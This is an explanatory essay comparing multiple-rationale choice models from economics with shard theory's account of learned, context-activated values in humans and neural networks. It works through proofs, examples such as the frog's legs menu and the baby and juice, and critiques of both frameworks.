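# Where multiple-rationale choice models fall short as formal models of shards

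## What a rationale is and what a shard is

Multiple-rationale choice models and shard theory are two accounts of why an agent's choices may not fit any single set of preferences. The first comes from economics. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002), Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler explained inconsistent choices by attributing several preference rankings to the agent, each of which accounts for some of the choices. The second comes from AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 that a person's values consist of many learned influences on decisions, which they called shards, and that different situations activate different shards. They wrote mainly about the human brain, but the same account may apply to artificial neural networks that learn from reward.

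Economists' multiple-rationale choice models and shard theory both replace one master preference with several, and both can let the agent's circumstances help determine which of them matters. Whether the choice models can serve as a formal version of shard theory, with one ranking for each shard, depends on what a ranking is and what a shard is.

### Choices and rankings

The economists' model begins with a finite set of options, X. A menu is any nonempty subset of X, and the agent chooses one option from it. A choice function, c, assigns to every menu A the chosen option, c(A). It records only the agent's behaviour. With three options there are seven menus, so the choice function has seven entries, and with ten options it has 1,023.

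The usual explanation of such a record is that the agent has a single ranking of all the options and chooses the highest-ranked option from each menu. The ranking is complete (it compares every pair of options) and strict (it has no ties). This explanation works exactly when the choice function satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that if the agent chooses an option from a menu, it still chooses that option when any of the others are removed.

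An agent satisfies IIA exactly when a single ranking explains its choices. If an option is the best of ten, it is still the best of any five that include it, so an agent with one ranking satisfies IIA. Conversely, if an agent satisfies IIA, we can build its ranking by placing its choice from the whole of X first, its choice from what remains second, and so on. The agent chose the highest-ranked member of any menu from a set containing that option and everything ranked below it. This set includes the whole menu, so by IIA the agent chooses the same option from the menu.

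Kalai and colleagues take their first example of an IIA violation from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. A restaurant customer orders chicken when the menu is chicken and steak, but steak when the menu also includes frog's legs. IIA requires that a customer who chooses steak from the longer menu also choose it from the shorter one. No single ranking can explain both choices, because the first requires chicken to rank above steak and the second requires the reverse.

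The customer may be choosing sensibly. The economist Amartya Sen attributed choices of this kind to the "epistemic value of the menu", meaning that the customer can infer something about the quality of the other dishes from the presence of frog's legs. Perhaps he trusts a restaurant that serves frog's legs to cook a decent steak.

The multiple-rationale model accommodates him by allowing more than one ranking. A list of strict rankings ≻₁, …, ≻ₖ, called rationales, rationalizes the choice function c if, for every menu A, the option c(A) is the best in A under at least one of them. Two rationales are enough for the dinner, one with steak above chicken and one with chicken above steak. Such a list always exists, because each menu can be given its own ranking. Kalai and colleagues therefore look for the shortest list, and their theorems concern its length.

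### What the definition leaves open

The definition requires only that at least one ranking fit each choice. It does not assign rankings to menus or explain why one ranking should apply rather than another.

The dinner shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that the customer never orders frog's legs when he can have something else. One pair of rationales that fits him is this:

- steak, then chicken, then frog's legs, for menus with frog's legs on them;
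- chicken, then steak, then frog's legs, for all other menus.

When the menu is steak and frog's legs, he orders steak. Steak is the best choice under both rankings, so we can't tell from it which ranking he used. The same is true when the menu is chicken and frog's legs. The two rankings lead to different choices on only two of the seven menus.

If frog's legs move up to second place in both rankings, the new pair still satisfies the definition, because the steak-first ranking fits every order of steak and the chicken-first ranking fits every order of chicken. But the rule about when each ranking applies no longer matches the customer's choices. Offered chicken and frog's legs, a customer who followed the rule would use the steak-first ranking and order frog's legs, whereas this customer orders chicken. Under the model, both pairs are equally good, though only the first fits the simple rule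 about the menu.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their method "context-free" because it uses no information except the choices themselves. An observer who knows what the options are and what the agent may have in mind can often explain the choices better. Kalai and colleagues borrow another example from Sen, in which a guest at a college tea party always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Anyone who knows about tea parties will guess that the guest does not want to look greedy. An observer who saw only the choices and searched for the shortest list of rankings would reach a very different explanation. Kalai and colleagues add that if the guest's concern about greed came to light, the observer should include it in the description of the options, and that explaining the choices by several rankings would be inappropriate even if the list were short.

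The idea that the menu selects the ranking is thus an addition to the model. Kalai and colleagues offer it as "one possible interpretation", in which the agent sorts menus into groups, as if each group were a different state of the world, and applies one ranking to each group. Apesteguia and Ballester (2008), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, are similarly cautious, writing that it is "as if" the decision-maker had such a division in mind. The interpretation is very natural for the dinner, where a single item, frog's legs, separates the two groups. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that much of the explanation's appeal comes from the simplicity of that boundary. The definition does not require the boundary to be simple, or require one at all.

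### The baby and the juice

Pope and Turner start from learning. Their main example is a baby who comes to seek out juice, and *Shard Theory*, a 2024 essay on whether the account is true of humans, retells it. The baby first gets some juice more or less by luck. The taste of sugar sets off the brain's reward circuitry, and the brain reinforces, or strengthens, the computations that led to the reward, such as those that moved the hand towards the pouch. When the baby next sees a pouch, the same computations are more likely to run. In time the baby also learns to go looking for the pouch and to keep track of where it might be when it is out of sight.

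By then the baby has acquired a juice-shard. Pope and Turner define a shard as a set of contextually activated computations that influence decisions and stem from similar past reinforcement events. The juice-shard is about juice as the baby pictures it. It need not be about the reward signal that produced it, just as a person can want to see a friend without wanting a change in brain chemistry.

A baby old enough to plan has more than one shard. Suppose this one has also learned to enjoy adults' attention, and an adult waves from one side of the room while a pouch of juice sits on the other. Both shards become active, but the baby can follow only one plan at a time. Pope and Turner say that the active juice-shard "bids" for plans that end in juice, and perhaps against plans that don't. This is a metaphor for a causal effect, in which the shard influences planning in the ways that, in the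 past, made plans ending in juice more likely to go ahead. A shard need not be an agent with foresight, and some shards may be little more than reflexes. The baby may crawl to the juice, crawl to the adult, or set off for one and turn back for the other.

The "context" in "contextually activated" means something different in each account. In the usual interpretation of the multiple-rationale model, the context that picks out a ranking is the menu. In shard theory, it is the input reaching a circuit, such as what the baby sees, remembers or is thinking about. *Shard Theory*, a reference page on the alignment research website the Alignment Forum, describes this context in terms of "cognitive inputs" and applies the idea to both biological and artificial networks.

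The two kinds of context overlap, since a diner who reads a menu takes it in as input, but inputs can change while the menu stays the same. The baby can crawl to the table or to the adult whether or not the pouch is in plain view, but the juice-shard receives the sight of the pouch as input only when it is in view. If the baby goes to the table on one occasion and to the adult on another, a choice function cannot record both facts, because it allows one choice per menu. An economist could make the standard repair of treating "table with the pouch in view" and "table with the pouch hidden" as different options, but then someone has to know which inputs matter before the modelling starts, which a context-free method does not require.

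### Five differences

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the multiple-rationale model with shard theory. The comparison below is this report's own, and neither group of authors is committed to it.

| | Rationale | Shard |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Ranks every pair of options | May bear on only a few plans |
| Degree of activation | None | Weaker or stronger, depending on the input |
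| Separateness | One is enough to explain each choice | Several can shape the same choice |
| Origin | Left open | Past reinforcement |
| Change over time | None | Grows stronger with reinforcement |

Completeness is a weak requirement when a rationale ranks three dishes, but a much stronger one when X contains every plan that a baby might carry out. Each rationale must then rank stacking blocks above or below banging a spoon, even though a juice-shard presumably has no influence on that choice. Strict rankings have no ties, so the two plans can't be ranked equally to represent this lack of influence. A modeller can fill the gaps arbitrarily, but part of the ranking would then correspond to nothing in the baby, even if the choices fit just as well, as they did wherever frog's legs went in the customer's rankings.

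A ranking also doesn't show how far steak is above chicken, and it cannot apply at half strength. Activation, the degree to which a shard influences a decision in a given context, is supposed to vary. A pouch within reach might activate the juice-shard strongly, and a passing memory of juice only a little. The sources are less definite about this than the table suggests. According to the Alignment Forum's *Shard Theory* page, reinforcement makes a shard more likely to trigger on similar inputs, which could also be true of a shard that is only ever on or off. The claim that activation comes in degrees rests more on the idea of bidding, in which competing influences affect one plan and some presumably count for more than others.

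The two accounts also differ over separateness. In the multiple-rationale model of Kalai and colleagues, the decision-maker "always applies a single rationale to any particular choice problem". Two rationales may recommend the same dish, but either alone would have explained the order. Two shards can together get a plan chosen that neither would have favoured most, which this model cannot express. For example, the baby might point at the juice and hold out both arms to the adult. A formal account of such cases needs a combination rule that turns several simultaneous bids into one decision, and Pope and Turner do not supply one. Kalai and colleagues discuss a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale, and suggest that two opposed rationales, which he tries to balance in every choice, may explain him better than their own method can.

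The multiple-rationale model is not meant to explain where an agent's rankings come from. An observer looks for rankings that fit a record of choices and need not ask how the agent acquired them. For shards, the history is part of the definition. If two circuits had identical effects on behaviour, but one was inborn and the other grew out of reinforcement, only the second would be a shard. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, gives an example from adulthood. When someone sees a friend smile and finds it rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. The result is a "friendship-shard", which inclines the person to seek the friend's company when the friend is next nearby.

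The last difference, which follows from this one, is that a choice function does not represent time. It lists what the agent would take from each menu, and the rationales behind the list stay the same however often the agent acts on them. An economist could draw up a new choice function for the baby every month and fit new rankings to each, but nothing in the model would link one month's rankings to the next, as reinforcement does. If the baby reaches for the pouch on Monday and finds juice in it, the circuits behind the reaching are a little stronger on Tuesday.

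## The case for several complete rankings

A model can describe well what an agent with contextual values will choose even if it leaves out degrees of activation and the history of reinforcement. With two rankings, both of the restaurant customer's orders make sense, because each is the best available by some standard he might endorse. The economist doesn't need a theory of how the customer's mind works.

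The explanation is most convincing when it needs few rankings and someone can state in a sentence when each one applies.

### Acting morally until it costs too much

Kalai and colleagues describe an agent who aims to be as moral as possible but gives up on morality when it would leave the agent too badly off. For each option x, u(x) measures how moral it is and v(x) measures how good it is for the agent, and v* is a threshold. From a menu, the agent takes the option with the highest u if its v-value is above v*. If that v-value is below v*, the agent takes the option with the highest v.

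Suppose that a woman is deciding what to do with a month's salary, and that her threshold v* is 3.

| Option | u (moral) | v (selfish) |
|---|---|---|
| Give it all away | 10 | 1 |
| Give a tenth away | 6 | 5 |
| Keep it all | 1 | 9 |

If she can only give away a tenth of her salary or keep everything, she gives a tenth, because that is the more moral option and its v-value of 5 is above the threshold. If she can also give away all of it, that becomes the most moral option, but its v-value is only 1, so she turns to self-interest and keeps everything. Adding a more generous option therefore makes her switch from giving a tenth to keeping everything, which violates IIA.

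Two rankings, one moral and one selfish, explain all her choices, and they would still be enough if she had a hundred options. The rule for switching between them is simple, and she would probably recognize both rankings as her own values. Few cases better support treating contextual values as rankings.

Even here the two values are less separate than the rankings suggest. When she gives a tenth, the moral ranking explains the choice, but she has already checked what it will cost her and could have decided against it out of self-interest. The multiple-rationale model can't represent that check, because it is part of the switching rule, which the definition leaves out.

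Kalai and colleagues also describe a "twin" of this procedure, in which the threshold applies to u. The agent takes the most moral option if its u-value is above some u*, and otherwise takes the option with the highest v. One ranking explains all of this agent's choices, even though it also seems to have two values. We can put the options with u above u* first, in order of u, and the rest below them in order of v, and the agent always takes the highest one on the menu. So the number of rankings an observer needs to explain an agent's choices can differ from the number of values the agent consults.

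### How many rankings are enough

With N options, N rankings are always enough to explain an agent's choices, because each ranking can put a different option first, and whatever the agent chooses is then the best option under one of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are enough.

If the full set X has N options, N − 1 rankings are enough to explain every choice the agent makes. Let b be any option the agent does not choose from X. Each of the other N − 1 options gets a ranking that puts it first, b second, and the rest in any order. If the agent chooses an option a other than b from a menu A, the ranking with a first explains the choice. If the agent chooses b from A, then A must lack some option x, because the agent does not choose b from X. The ranking with x first puts b second, so b is its best option in A.

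The proof assumes nothing about the agent, so two rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices among three dishes. There are 24 possible choice functions, since the customer can order any of the three dishes from the full menu and either dish from each of the three pairs. Six of them satisfy IIA and need one ranking, and the other 18 need exactly two. The small number of rankings therefore doesn't support the frog's-legs explanation, which is appealing only because of its switching rule. The same is true for the woman with the salary until she has more options. With ten options, an arbitrary choice function could need as many as nine rankings, while hers would still need two.

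As N grows, almost every choice function needs the full N − 1 rankings. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues suppose that N − 2 or fewer rankings explain some choice function, and show that the rankings can be adjusted so that no two have the same option on top. At least two options, a and b, are then not on top of any ranking. Suppose that at most half of the rankings place a above b (if more do, swap the names), and let T be the set of options on top of those rankings. The agent can never choose a from a menu that contains a, b and all of T, because a member of T beats a in the rankings that place a above b, and b beats a in the others.

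There are many such menus. At least (N − 2)/2 other options can each be included or left out, which gives at least 2^((N−2)/2) menus on which the agent must avoid a. A choice function picked at random avoids a on any one of them with probability at most 1 − 1/N. There are fewer than N² · 2^N ways to pick a, b and T, so the share of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 rankings is at most

N² · 2^N · (1 − 1/N)^(2^((N−2)/2)).

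The last factor shrinks much faster than the others grow. At N = 20 the bound is already about 0.16 per cent.

This result counts all possible choice functions equally, but people do not choose at random. It is still useful for interpreting a low number of rankings. If two rankings explain someone's choices from every menu of 20 options, that is very unlikely to be an accident.

### Always taking the second-best

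The guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake falls between these extremes. So do the restaurant customers, mentioned by the economist Daniel McFadden, who order the second-cheapest wine. Kalai and colleagues prove that an agent who always chooses the second-best of N options needs log₂ N rankings, rounded up to a whole number. For eight slices of cake, numbered from 1 (the largest) to 8 (the smallest), three rankings are enough:

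- 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7
- 3, 4, 1, 2, 7, 8, 5, 6
- 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4

If slices 3, 7 and 8 are on the plate, the guest takes 7, which is the best of them under the bottom ranking. If the slices are 6, 7 and 8, he also takes 7, which is the best of them under the middle ranking.

The list is built by repeatedly doubling the number of slices. Two slices need one ranking, with the smaller slice first, and each doubling adds one more ranking. Eight slices split into a large group (1 to 4) and a small group (5 to 8), each of which two rankings can handle. Joining those rankings end to end, with the large group first, gives the top two lines. They cover any plate with at least two slices from the large group, because the second-largest slice on the plate is then the second-largest from that group. They also cover any plate with no slices from the large group. If there is exactly one, the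 guest takes the largest slice from the small group, which the bottom line covers.

No shorter list of rankings would work. Let z be the smallest slice, and for every other slice note which rankings place it above z. No slice can be above z in every ranking, because a guest offered only that slice and z takes z. Kalai and colleagues also show, after a harmless rearrangement of the rankings, that two slices cannot be above z in exactly the same rankings. If they were, no ranking would explain why the guest takes the smaller of the two when z is also on the plate. With n rankings, there are 2ⁿ − 1 sets of rankings that leave at least one out, so there can be at most 2ⁿ − 1 slices besides z, or 2ⁿ in all. For example, two rankings can handle at most four slices.

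The guest's choices require three rankings out of a possible seven, which is a sign of order, and with 1,024 slices they would require only ten out of a possible 1,023. But the rankings, such as slice 3 first, then slice 4, then slice 1, don't describe what he values. He cares about size and about not looking greedy, and neither concern appears in them. A high count can mislead as well, since the voter who always picks the median candidate follows an equally simple rule and needs almost the maximum number of rankings.

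### An explanation for everything

*Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues, 2022) calls the multiple-rationale model "non-testable", because every choice function fits some list of rankings. This is a serious problem for using the model as evidence about values. Finding several rankings that explain an agent's choices doesn't show that the agent has several contextual values, because a list of rankings would also explain the choices of an agent that rolled a die once for each menu and stuck to the result.

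The theory that each agent has a single ranking faces the same objection. Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* that it also fits everything once the options are described finely enough. If steak on a menu with frog's legs and steak on a menu without them count as different options, then no option appears on two menus and no two choices can conflict. Whether a theory of choice can be refuted always depends on what the modeller holds fixed. With several rankings, the modeller can limit the number of rankings or restrict how the agent selects among them.

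Kalai and colleagues limit the number of rankings, treating an explanation as less meaningful the more it needs. The claim that two rankings explain an agent's choices among 20 options is easy to refute, since almost any random record of choices would refute it. But there is no obvious point at which the number becomes too large, and finding the smallest number that works can be hard. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, when the record covers an arbitrary collection of menus, finding the shortest list of rankings is an NP-complete problem, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable time. The problem is easier if the observer knows what the agent chooses from every menu, but 20 options make 1,048,575 menus. A realistic record covers only a few of them, and a low count from a short record is weak evidence because fewer choices take fewer rankings to explain.

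Kalai and colleagues admit that counting rankings is crude and call for research on "structured" explanations, in which a rule selects the rankings. Two later models include such rules.

### Fixed priorities and changing attention

Dietrich and List object that a ranking alone explains little about why someone made a choice. If someone is asked why she became a teacher and not a banker, "because I preferred it" explains little, while a better answer might mention promoting learning and contributing to society. In their model of reason-based choice, an agent therefore sees each option as a bundle of properties and pays attention to only some of them. The context determines which properties matter, and a single fixed relation ranks the bundles.

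Their example is a basket of fruit at a dinner party, where taking a piece is polite if it is not the last of its kind. A guest called William ranks any polite choice above any impolite one and, within each group, larger fruit above smaller. When the basket holds two small apples and a big banana, he sees the apples as small and polite and the banana only as big, so he takes an apple. When someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear, the smell of chocolate makes him forget his manners and he takes the banana. Like the frog's legs, the pear changes what he chooses even though he does not choose it. His ranking of the bundles stays the same throughout.

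A function M assigns to each context K the set M(K) of properties that matter there. The agent sees option x as the bundle of properties in M(K) that x has in K, and chooses the option whose bundle ranks highest. Dietrich and List require M to assign the same set to any two contexts that share all their context properties, such as whether there is chocolate in the basket. A modeller who claims that William's concerns have changed must therefore point to something in the situation that changed them.

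Dietrich and List also allow the context to include more than the menu, such as background music, the temperature of the room, or whether the agent is sober. This helps with the baby and the juice, because "pouch in view" and "pouch hidden" can be two contexts with the same options.

Reason-based choice can be refuted if the modeller fixes the list of properties in advance. Dietrich and List prove that an agent's choices fit the model exactly when they meet two conditions. First, the agent must treat options alike if they have the same listed properties in a context. Second, the agent must choose an available bundle of properties if, for each rival bundle in that context, the agent has chosen the first bundle in some context where that rival was also available. The fruit list mentions size, politeness and chocolate but not the kind of fruit, so a small banana and a small apple have the same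 listed properties when each is the last of its kind. A guest who takes the banana over the apple therefore refutes the model for that list.

The modeller can respond by adding "banana" to the list, and may have good reason to. But if the modeller adds a separate property for every option on every menu, the model fits everything again, as Dietrich and List acknowledge, so the restriction is only as well justified as the choice of properties on the list.

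Even a good list may allow several explanations of the same choices. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who prefers coffee in red cups to peppermint tea in blue ones, but only because of the taste. A model in which only the colour of the cup matters predicts the same choices, although colour is not one of the drinker's reasons. The existing choices cannot distinguish the two explanations, but a new choice with the cups swapped would. Dietrich and List suggest preferring simpler explanations and using other evidence, such as what people report about their reasons or how their brains respond to particular properties. This is sensible, but it gives up the advantage of needing no psychology.

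Reason-based choice comes much closer to overlapping values than the multiple-rationale model. Size and politeness can both matter in the same choice, and the relation can trade them off. William always puts politeness first, but another guest might rank a medium-sized polite fruit above a big impolite one, and the big impolite one above a small polite one. The relation also doesn't have to compare every pair of bundles, so a concern with juice can leave stacking blocks and banging a spoon unranked.

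The model still cannot represent how much a property matters, only whether it matters in a given context. Politeness therefore cannot matter gradually less as the smell of chocolate gets stronger. A modeller can get this effect by including the strength of the smell in the bundles and ranking them separately for each level. But the effect then comes from a long list of special cases, and nothing in the model explains why they should form a gradual pattern.

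### The option that stands out

*Context-sensitive rationality* (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2023) keeps complete rankings and restricts how the agent selects one. Each option has a ranking attached, and the options are ordered by salience, which is how much they stand out. The agent chooses by the ranking attached to the most salient option on the menu. Equally salient options share a ranking. For the dinner, frog's legs are the most salient dish, and their ranking places steak above chicken. Chicken and steak share a ranking in which chicken comes first.

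An observer can work out part of the salience order from the agent's choices. Suppose that adding an option x to a menu makes the agent switch from one of the old options to another. The model can explain this switch only if x brought in a new ranking, so x must be more salient than every option already on the menu. Petralia (2022) proves in *Essays on Bounded Rationality* that choices fit the model exactly when inferences of this kind never imply that two options are each more salient than the other.

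This rules out some behaviour that two unrestricted rankings would explain. For example, a customer might order chicken over steak, and either of them over frog's legs, when offered only two dishes, but order frog's legs when offered all three. Adding chicken to steak and frog's legs moves him from steak to frog's legs, so chicken must be more salient than steak. But adding steak to chicken and frog's legs moves him from chicken to frog's legs, which requires steak to be more salient than chicken, so no salience order can explain his choices. The model excludes only the six of the 24 choice functions on three dishes that follow this pattern, but Petralia's numerical estimates indicate that it is much more selective when there are more options.

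The test depends on a complete and transitive salience order. *Semantics meets attractiveness* (2022), an earlier version of the work, shows that a more general form of the model without this requirement fits any behaviour.

Petralia proves that any choices that pass the test also fit a model of limited attention, in which the agent has one ranking but does not consider every option. The customer might always like steak best but overlook it when the menu is short. In that case the context changes his attention but not his values, and we cannot tell from his choices which model is right.

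Salience gives contextual values a cue in the situation that brings a ranking into play, which they lacked in the multiple-rationale model. The sight of a pouch activates the juice-shard in a similar way, but in the salience model the cue has to be one of the options, so a passing memory of juice would not count. The model makes no progress on overlap, because the most salient option determines the ranking and the other rankings have no influence on that choice. If juice is slightly more salient to the baby than the adult is, the juice ranking alone determines what the baby chooses.

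A third restricted model, from Ellis and Masatlioglu's *Choice with Endogenous Categorization* (2021), describes an agent who sorts options into categories by comparing them with a reference point, as when a fan sees a $5 soda as a bargain at the stadium and a rip-off in a grocery store. Moving the reference point can change how options in different categories compare, but it cannot change the ranking of two options that remain in the same category. This condition makes the model testable and excludes models in which the weight on a consideration shifts continuously with the reference point. Ellis and Masatlioglu note that many categories can approximate some of these excluded models, but not those in which the weight depends on the reference point alone.

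## The case for graded, learned value circuits

Ellis and Masatlioglu's condition excludes considerations whose weight shifts continuously with the reference point. Shard theorists think that human values shift similarly with a person's situation, and that a value can have a large influence in one situation and a small one in another, depending on how the person learned it.

### Where a value is strongest

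Pope and Turner assume that the fine wiring of the cortex is mostly random at birth, that the brain learns to predict what it will experience next, which gives it a model of the world, and that it reinforces the thoughts that led to reward. CHAI's summary describes their theory as starting from ideas grounded in neuroscience.

If the wiring starts out random, the genes can't specify embarrassment about a drunken text message, because they can't encode which circuits will one day represent text messages. They can specify something simpler, such as a circuit that produces a reward when a hungry person tastes sugar. Most of what people value would then have to come from learning.

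Reinforcement makes a computation more likely to run again in similar contexts. Pope and Turner infer that a value is most strongly active in the situations where reinforcement built it up. This claim is more explicit about degrees of activation than their talk of bidding. They base it on their intuitions about reinforcement learning, on introspection and on how people behave, and they mention theoretical arguments that they don't set out. This support makes the hypothesis plausible, but the behaviour that suggested it isn't an independent test of it.

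### Drowning children and candy bars

Pope and Turner's main example comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people would ruin a good pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. They suppose that the brain has a built-in reward for seeing someone smile. Over the years, a person earns this reward by making children happy or by helping a lost child find their parents. These events mostly happen face to face, so the resulting child-shard responds most strongly to a child in view. Knowing that a child exists activates it less, and the thought that people are suffering somewhere activates altruistic shards more weakly still.

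Pope and Turner explain people's insensitivity to numbers in the same way. What people will pay to protect children grows much more slowly than the number of children at risk. It may grow logarithmically, in which case each tenfold increase in the number adds the same amount to the payment. Pope and Turner argue that the altruism-shard grew out of encounters with one person at a time, and that nothing in that history would make its influence proportional to the number of people in need. Their explanation differs from the usual suspicion that people can't multiply.

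An economist could accept all this and still represent the choices with a single ranking. Saving a child in front of you and saving a distant child are different options, so one ranking can put saving the nearby child above keeping the money and saving the distant child below it. The choices then satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Shard theory offers an account of where the ranking came from, which the economist wasn't trying to give.

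Food choices are harder for the economist to explain. People choosing a snack for later are more likely to pick fruit over a candy bar if they have just eaten than if they are hungry. Psychologists call this projection bias, and a common explanation is that people wrongly expect their future tastes to match their present ones. Many adults know they will crave the candy bar later, so Pope and Turner disagree with this explanation. They think that after a meal the shards involved in deliberation are more active than the ones involved in craving, and that hunger reverses this.

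The options are now the same on both occasions, so a choice function can't record both choices. Dietrich and List's model can, by treating hunger as part of the context. Two rankings, one for hungry people and one for full ones, are then enough for fruit and candy bars. Degrees start to matter when hunger has many levels and the options are more varied. Suppose a man would take an apple over a candy bar just after eating, would give up the candy bar only for strawberries when slightly hungry, and wouldn't give it up for any fruit when ravenous. The model needs a different ranking for each level of hunger, whereas a single craving that grows with hunger covers all three.

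Pope and Turner apply the same reasoning to obedience, which they expect to be strongest when an authority figure is present, and to friendship. Turner finds that he is more inclined to make plans with friends when he is already with them. The theory has many applications, but Pope and Turner argue that, unlike an unlimited list of rankings, it cannot explain every possible behavior. Their example is an invented claim that tall sunflowers make people timid and easy to sell things to. They can find no history of reward that would connect sunflowers with timidity, so shard theory gives no reason to expect the effect.

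This restriction is real, but our limited knowledge of people's histories weakens it. Nobody has a record of every reward in someone's childhood, and it is often easy to imagine one that would explain the behavior. Pope and Turner admit that their explanations have some gaps. Many people take $500 now over $505 slightly later, yet prefer the $505 when both payments are far off. Pope and Turner suggest that near and distant payments activate different shards, but they have no satisfying account of why. They also found an experiment on pigeons that seems to contradict their explanation of the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already put into it.

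### Why a shard is not a small agent

Pope and Turner estimate that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. A shard does not have its own model of the world or workspace for thinking. Pope and Turner reject the picture, suggested by talk of bidding, of shards as a committee of little people with their own plans.

Some shards are more sophisticated, however. Pope and Turner describe a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle because she knows the sight of sweets will tempt her. They think shards that can plan are keeping her sweet-shard from becoming fully active. The planning shards look much more like agents than a thermostat does, so the denial applies to most shards and is a matter of degree for the rest.

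In *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022), Lawrence Chan contrasts shards with subagents. In the subagent models he has in mind, each part of the mind maximizes a utility function. By default, a shard does no planning or search of its own. It influences the planner in ways that have worked before. If remembering the taste of juice has often led to plans that end in juice, the juice-shard will tend to bring that memory to mind. But it is no more likely to draw attention to the pouch than to do anything else if that has never happened before. A rationale, by contrast, ranks every plan in X, including ones the baby has never come close to trying.

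A shard may also lack a consistent aim. Pope and Turner describe a family-shard made up of smaller subshards. One steers a person towards futures in which her family is happy, and another towards making her mother proud. Suppose that a job abroad would make her mother proud but everyone at home miserable. A single ranking for the family-shard has to place the job above or below staying at home, but the two subshards may favour different options, with nothing inside the shard to settle the conflict. Giving each shard one ranking could therefore be wrong even for an agent with only one shard.

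### Pieces of a utility function

Researchers sympathetic to the idea of shards disagree about what they are, and their versions call for different mathematics.

David Udell's 2022 overview, *Shard Theory*, describes shards as "what utility functions look like for bounded trained agents". A utility function in his sense orders all possible worlds, and no brain could store such an ordering. Udell proposes that the brain instead stores a rough version factored into a few terms, with each shard representing one term.

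The simplest way to write this down is as a sum. For the baby, let j(x) be the value of plan x to the juice-shard and a(x) its value to the shard for adults' attention. If the shards negotiated perfectly, Udell expects the baby's behaviour to resemble the maximization of one blended utility function, such as

U(x) = j(x) + a(x).

As long as the two terms stay fixed and no plans tie, U gives a single ranking and the baby satisfies IIA. Several rankings become useful when negotiation fails. Udell's example is a drinker who alternates between bingeing and carefully avoiding the bar. Most of his shards cooperate to keep him away from anything that would activate the alcoholic shard. If he comes across a drink anyway, that shard takes over.

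Shard theory comes closest to the multiple-rationale model in this case. The drinker has one ranking when he is away from alcohol and another when he is near it, and an observer could say in a sentence when each applies. But the rankings leave out the size of the alcoholic shard's term, which would determine how large another shard's term must be to outweigh it. Udell also allows that a shard may have its own feature detectors, in which case it could divide up the world differently from other shards, whereas rationales must all rank the same set of options.

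Pope and Turner are less willing to describe values in terms of utility. They say a utility function grades options and stays the same in every context, while values bid for and against options and vary with the context. On their view, Udell's sum at best describes what shards might eventually achieve together.

### A continuous distribution, or a ladder

Pope's description of shards makes it difficult even to count them. He imagines a three-layer neural network trained by reinforcement. We can call the network one agent or three agents that pass messages to each other, and the training is the same either way. Suppose the network earns rewards for manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people. If each layer handled only one of these tasks, and each reward changed only the layer responsible, each layer would acquire its own value. Three evaluations, one per layer, would then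 describe the network well.

Pope expects real networks to be much less tidy, because tasks overlap and training often strengthens computations that had little to do with the reward. He therefore pictures a continuous distribution of computations that implement values, and uses "shard" for a dense region of it. He compares asking for the true form of one of these values to asking which sample from a bell curve is the true one.

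If he is right, the length of the shortest list of rankings isn't a count of anything in the network. Two observers could agree about how the network works but draw the boundaries of the dense regions differently, so that one counts four shards and the other six. A suitable model would replace the list with a distribution over evaluations.

In a 2023 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Pope gave rankings a larger role. He said that people can compare and rank plans and outcomes, which he called their discriminative values. But he also said that people's values affect which plans occur to them. Someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her to safety, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although this would also get her out. Kalai and colleagues take the menu of options as given, so their model can't represent how values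 affect what is on it.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo wants to keep the idea of subagents, which Pope and Turner play down. He proposes a spectrum from simple heuristics to agents, with heuristics combining into larger units that pursue goals more and more consistently. For example, ordinary concern for other people's welfare might develop into a utilitarian subagent that judges every plan by its consequences for everyone. A complete ranking would suit this subagent quite well but a reflex very badly, since a reflex responds to one kind of input and compares nothing. A formal version of Ngo's proposal would need to explain how reflexes develop into such subagents, a question he complains that shard theorists neglect.

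### What the sceptics say is missing

Chan agrees with shard theorists that the standard model of a rational agent leaves out too much. But he found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying an agent's shards from a description of the agent. He also found no specific claims about what form bids take, how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine into an action. He was unsure how to identify a shard in a neural network or even in himself, and he urged shard theorists to produce a formalism, however simple.

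A toy example in one of his footnotes shows how much the missing parts matter. Each shard produces a number, and the agent follows one shard, chosen with probability proportional to e raised to that shard's number. If the baby's juice-shard produces 2 and her attention-shard produces 1, she follows the juice-shard about 73 per cent of the time. If seeing a pouch raises the juice-shard's number to 3, she follows it about 88 per cent of the time.

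Each shard's influence now varies by degree, as Pope and Turner want. But on any one occasion the baby still follows a single shard, just as the agent in the multiple-rationale model follows a single ranking. If she pointed at the juice while holding out her arms to the adult, one shard would have to produce both actions.

Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain* describes a similar system in the lamprey, a parasitic fish, and one reader of Pope and Turner took this account as support for their theory. Different regions of the lamprey's brain send bids for different actions, such as fleeing or building a nest, and the bid for fleeing gets stronger when a predator is near. A structure called the striatum lets only the strongest bid through, so one region controls each action even though the bids vary in strength. A rule that added the bids together would allow compromises. Pope and Turner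 say that a plan must somehow integrate several conflicting shards, which fits addition better, but the word "somehow" leaves the rule open.

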